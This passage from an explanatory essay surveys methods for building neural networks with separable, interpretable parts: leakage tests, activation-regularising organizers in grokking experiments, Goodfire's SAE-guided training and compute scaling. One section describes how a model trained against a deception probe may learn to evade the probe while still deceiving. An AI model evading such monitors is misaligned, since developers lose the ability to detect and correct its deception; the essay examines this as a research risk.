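The scores can carry more information than their names suggest, though. Suppose any score above 0.5 counts as "red wings", and training leads the network to give 0.9 to one red-winged species and 0.6 to another. The last step can then use the score to tell the two species apart, even though both have red wings. A researcher can check for this by changing 0.9 to 0.6. If the predicted species changes, the score carries information beyond whether the wings are red. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular leak, probably with some loss of accuracy.

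A stricter test is whether a part contains information it is not supposed to have. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0–4 to the first half of those numbers and 5–9 to the second. They then trained a new network to redraw all the digits from the second half alone. It could redraw 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every 0–4, so little information about those digits had reached the second half.

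### Rewarding regular activations

These methods need someone to decide in advance which subjects or concepts to separate. Sheppard and colleagues instead train a second network to model regular patterns in the first network's activations, and penalise the first network for activations that don't fit. They designed the second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, in response to the hypothesis that ordinary training leaves concepts fractured and entangled.

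The organizer is an autoencoder, but unlike an SAE it has very little room. In most of the experiments, it compresses a long list of activations into two numbers and rebuilds the list from them. The main network then trains on a combined loss:

loss = task loss + λ × organizer's reconstruction error

If a neuron's activation rises and falls in a regular wave, an organizer could rebuild the neuron from the wave's frequency and starting point, but it couldn't do this for a neuron with an arbitrary activation on each input.

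The software rescales the activations before computing the penalty, so the main network can't reduce the error by making them all smaller. The organizer learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, eventually only the top 10%. If it learned from all of them, it would adapt to the irregular ones, and the penalty would do less to change the main network.

The main test was the division task from their grokking experiments, where the median network with weight decay alone took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. Sheppard and colleagues tried four kinds of organizer, each with three ways of training it:

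| What the organizer compresses | Trained on best reconstructions | Trained on all activations | Random, never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention connection across many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |
| One MLP neuron across many problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| A layer's MLP neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |

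The selective organizers were the fastest in every row. Organizers with fixed random weights also helped considerably in two rows, so some of the benefit seems to come just from passing activations through a narrow bottleneck. Without weight decay, the fastest version reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of its eight runs never reached 99%.

The step counts don't include the organizer's own computation, and the team tuned the settings by trial and error. The version that follows one component across many problems also needs a slot for every possible input, which is impossible for ordinary language. Organizers that examine a whole layer on one input avoid this problem and were more reliable.

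Faster learning of a general rule is good evidence that the organizers improve what a network learns, but it doesn't show that the network has separable parts. Nobody removed a part of these networks to see whether the rest still worked. In the butterfly experiment, the networks with more symmetrical neurons drew the small body slightly less accurately, and one of them had many redundant neurons. Editing the butterfly's shape might mean changing all the copies, which is the problem that fracture causes.

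### Training on what interpretability tools detect

Interpretability tools can also guide training directly. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from February 2026, proposes choosing what a model learns from each example, which the company calls intentional design. Suppose a model trains on texts that solve maths problems in the style of a pirate. It gets better at maths but also begins to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses an SAE and calculates a score for each dictionary entry:

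score of entry i = fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∂L/∂h)

Here fᵢ is the entry's strength, dᵢ is its direction and h is the list of activations. The average over the text estimates how much the example affects that entry. An engineer, or another model following written instructions, could then accept the changes related to maths and reject those related to pirates.

Deleting the pirate directions from the update doesn't work, because training on the examples still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms succeed because they don't work against what the examples teach, though its current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviour.

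The same difficulty is behind the main objection to training against any internal detector. A model penalised whenever a probe detects deception may learn to evade the probe while continuing to deceive. Developers would then have a deceptive model and a probe that no longer detects the deception.

Goodfire agrees that simple versions of this training fail, but says that modified versions have held up. It cites its work on reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A probe supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes text written by the model in training. The model in training therefore can't improve its reward by rearranging its own activations and has to change what it writes. Goodfire reports that this method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens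 of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

That last result matters most because it suggests that the probe still works after training. But the essay gives no hallucination rates, and the frozen copy blocks only one way of evading the probe. The model could still learn to write false statements in a form that the copy doesn't represent as doubtful. People can catch many such errors by looking up the facts, so the method is safer to try on hallucination than on deception.

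Developers also lose an independent check if they use the same tool to train a model and to test it. For this reason, Amodei wants to reserve interpretability for testing. Goodfire suggests using fast tools such as SAEs during training and slower, more thorough ones before release. It concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent they can be of each other. Gradient routing is less exposed to both problems, because it controls which weights learn from an example and doesn't reward the model for how a detector scores its activations.

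### Whether scale makes clean structure cheaper

Two trends suggest that larger models could be easier to separate. When Gao and colleagues widened their sparse models without adding nonzero weights, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual models, leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, even though the number of reserved neurons and heads stayed the same. Filtering may not improve with model size. Research on deliberately corrupted training data suggests that the number of bad texts needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, so a filter would have to become more accurate.

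Neither trend directly measures the extra compute these methods need. The 5% or 6% figure for routing comes from one model of 254 million weights, and biology made up nearly 4% of its training text, probably far more than dangerous material would in practice. A better test would be to train routed models at several sizes up to billions of weights, keep the leakage constant and compare the extra compute. No one has published how much extra compute the organizers and Goodfire's methods need at different scales.

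The evidence so far therefore makes it plausible that developers could isolate one chosen subject in a large model with modest overhead. Making the whole model interpretable would take far more compute. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, but they have not yet kept sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even at the low end of their estimate, 100 times the compute, a one-month training run would take more than eight years on the same chips.
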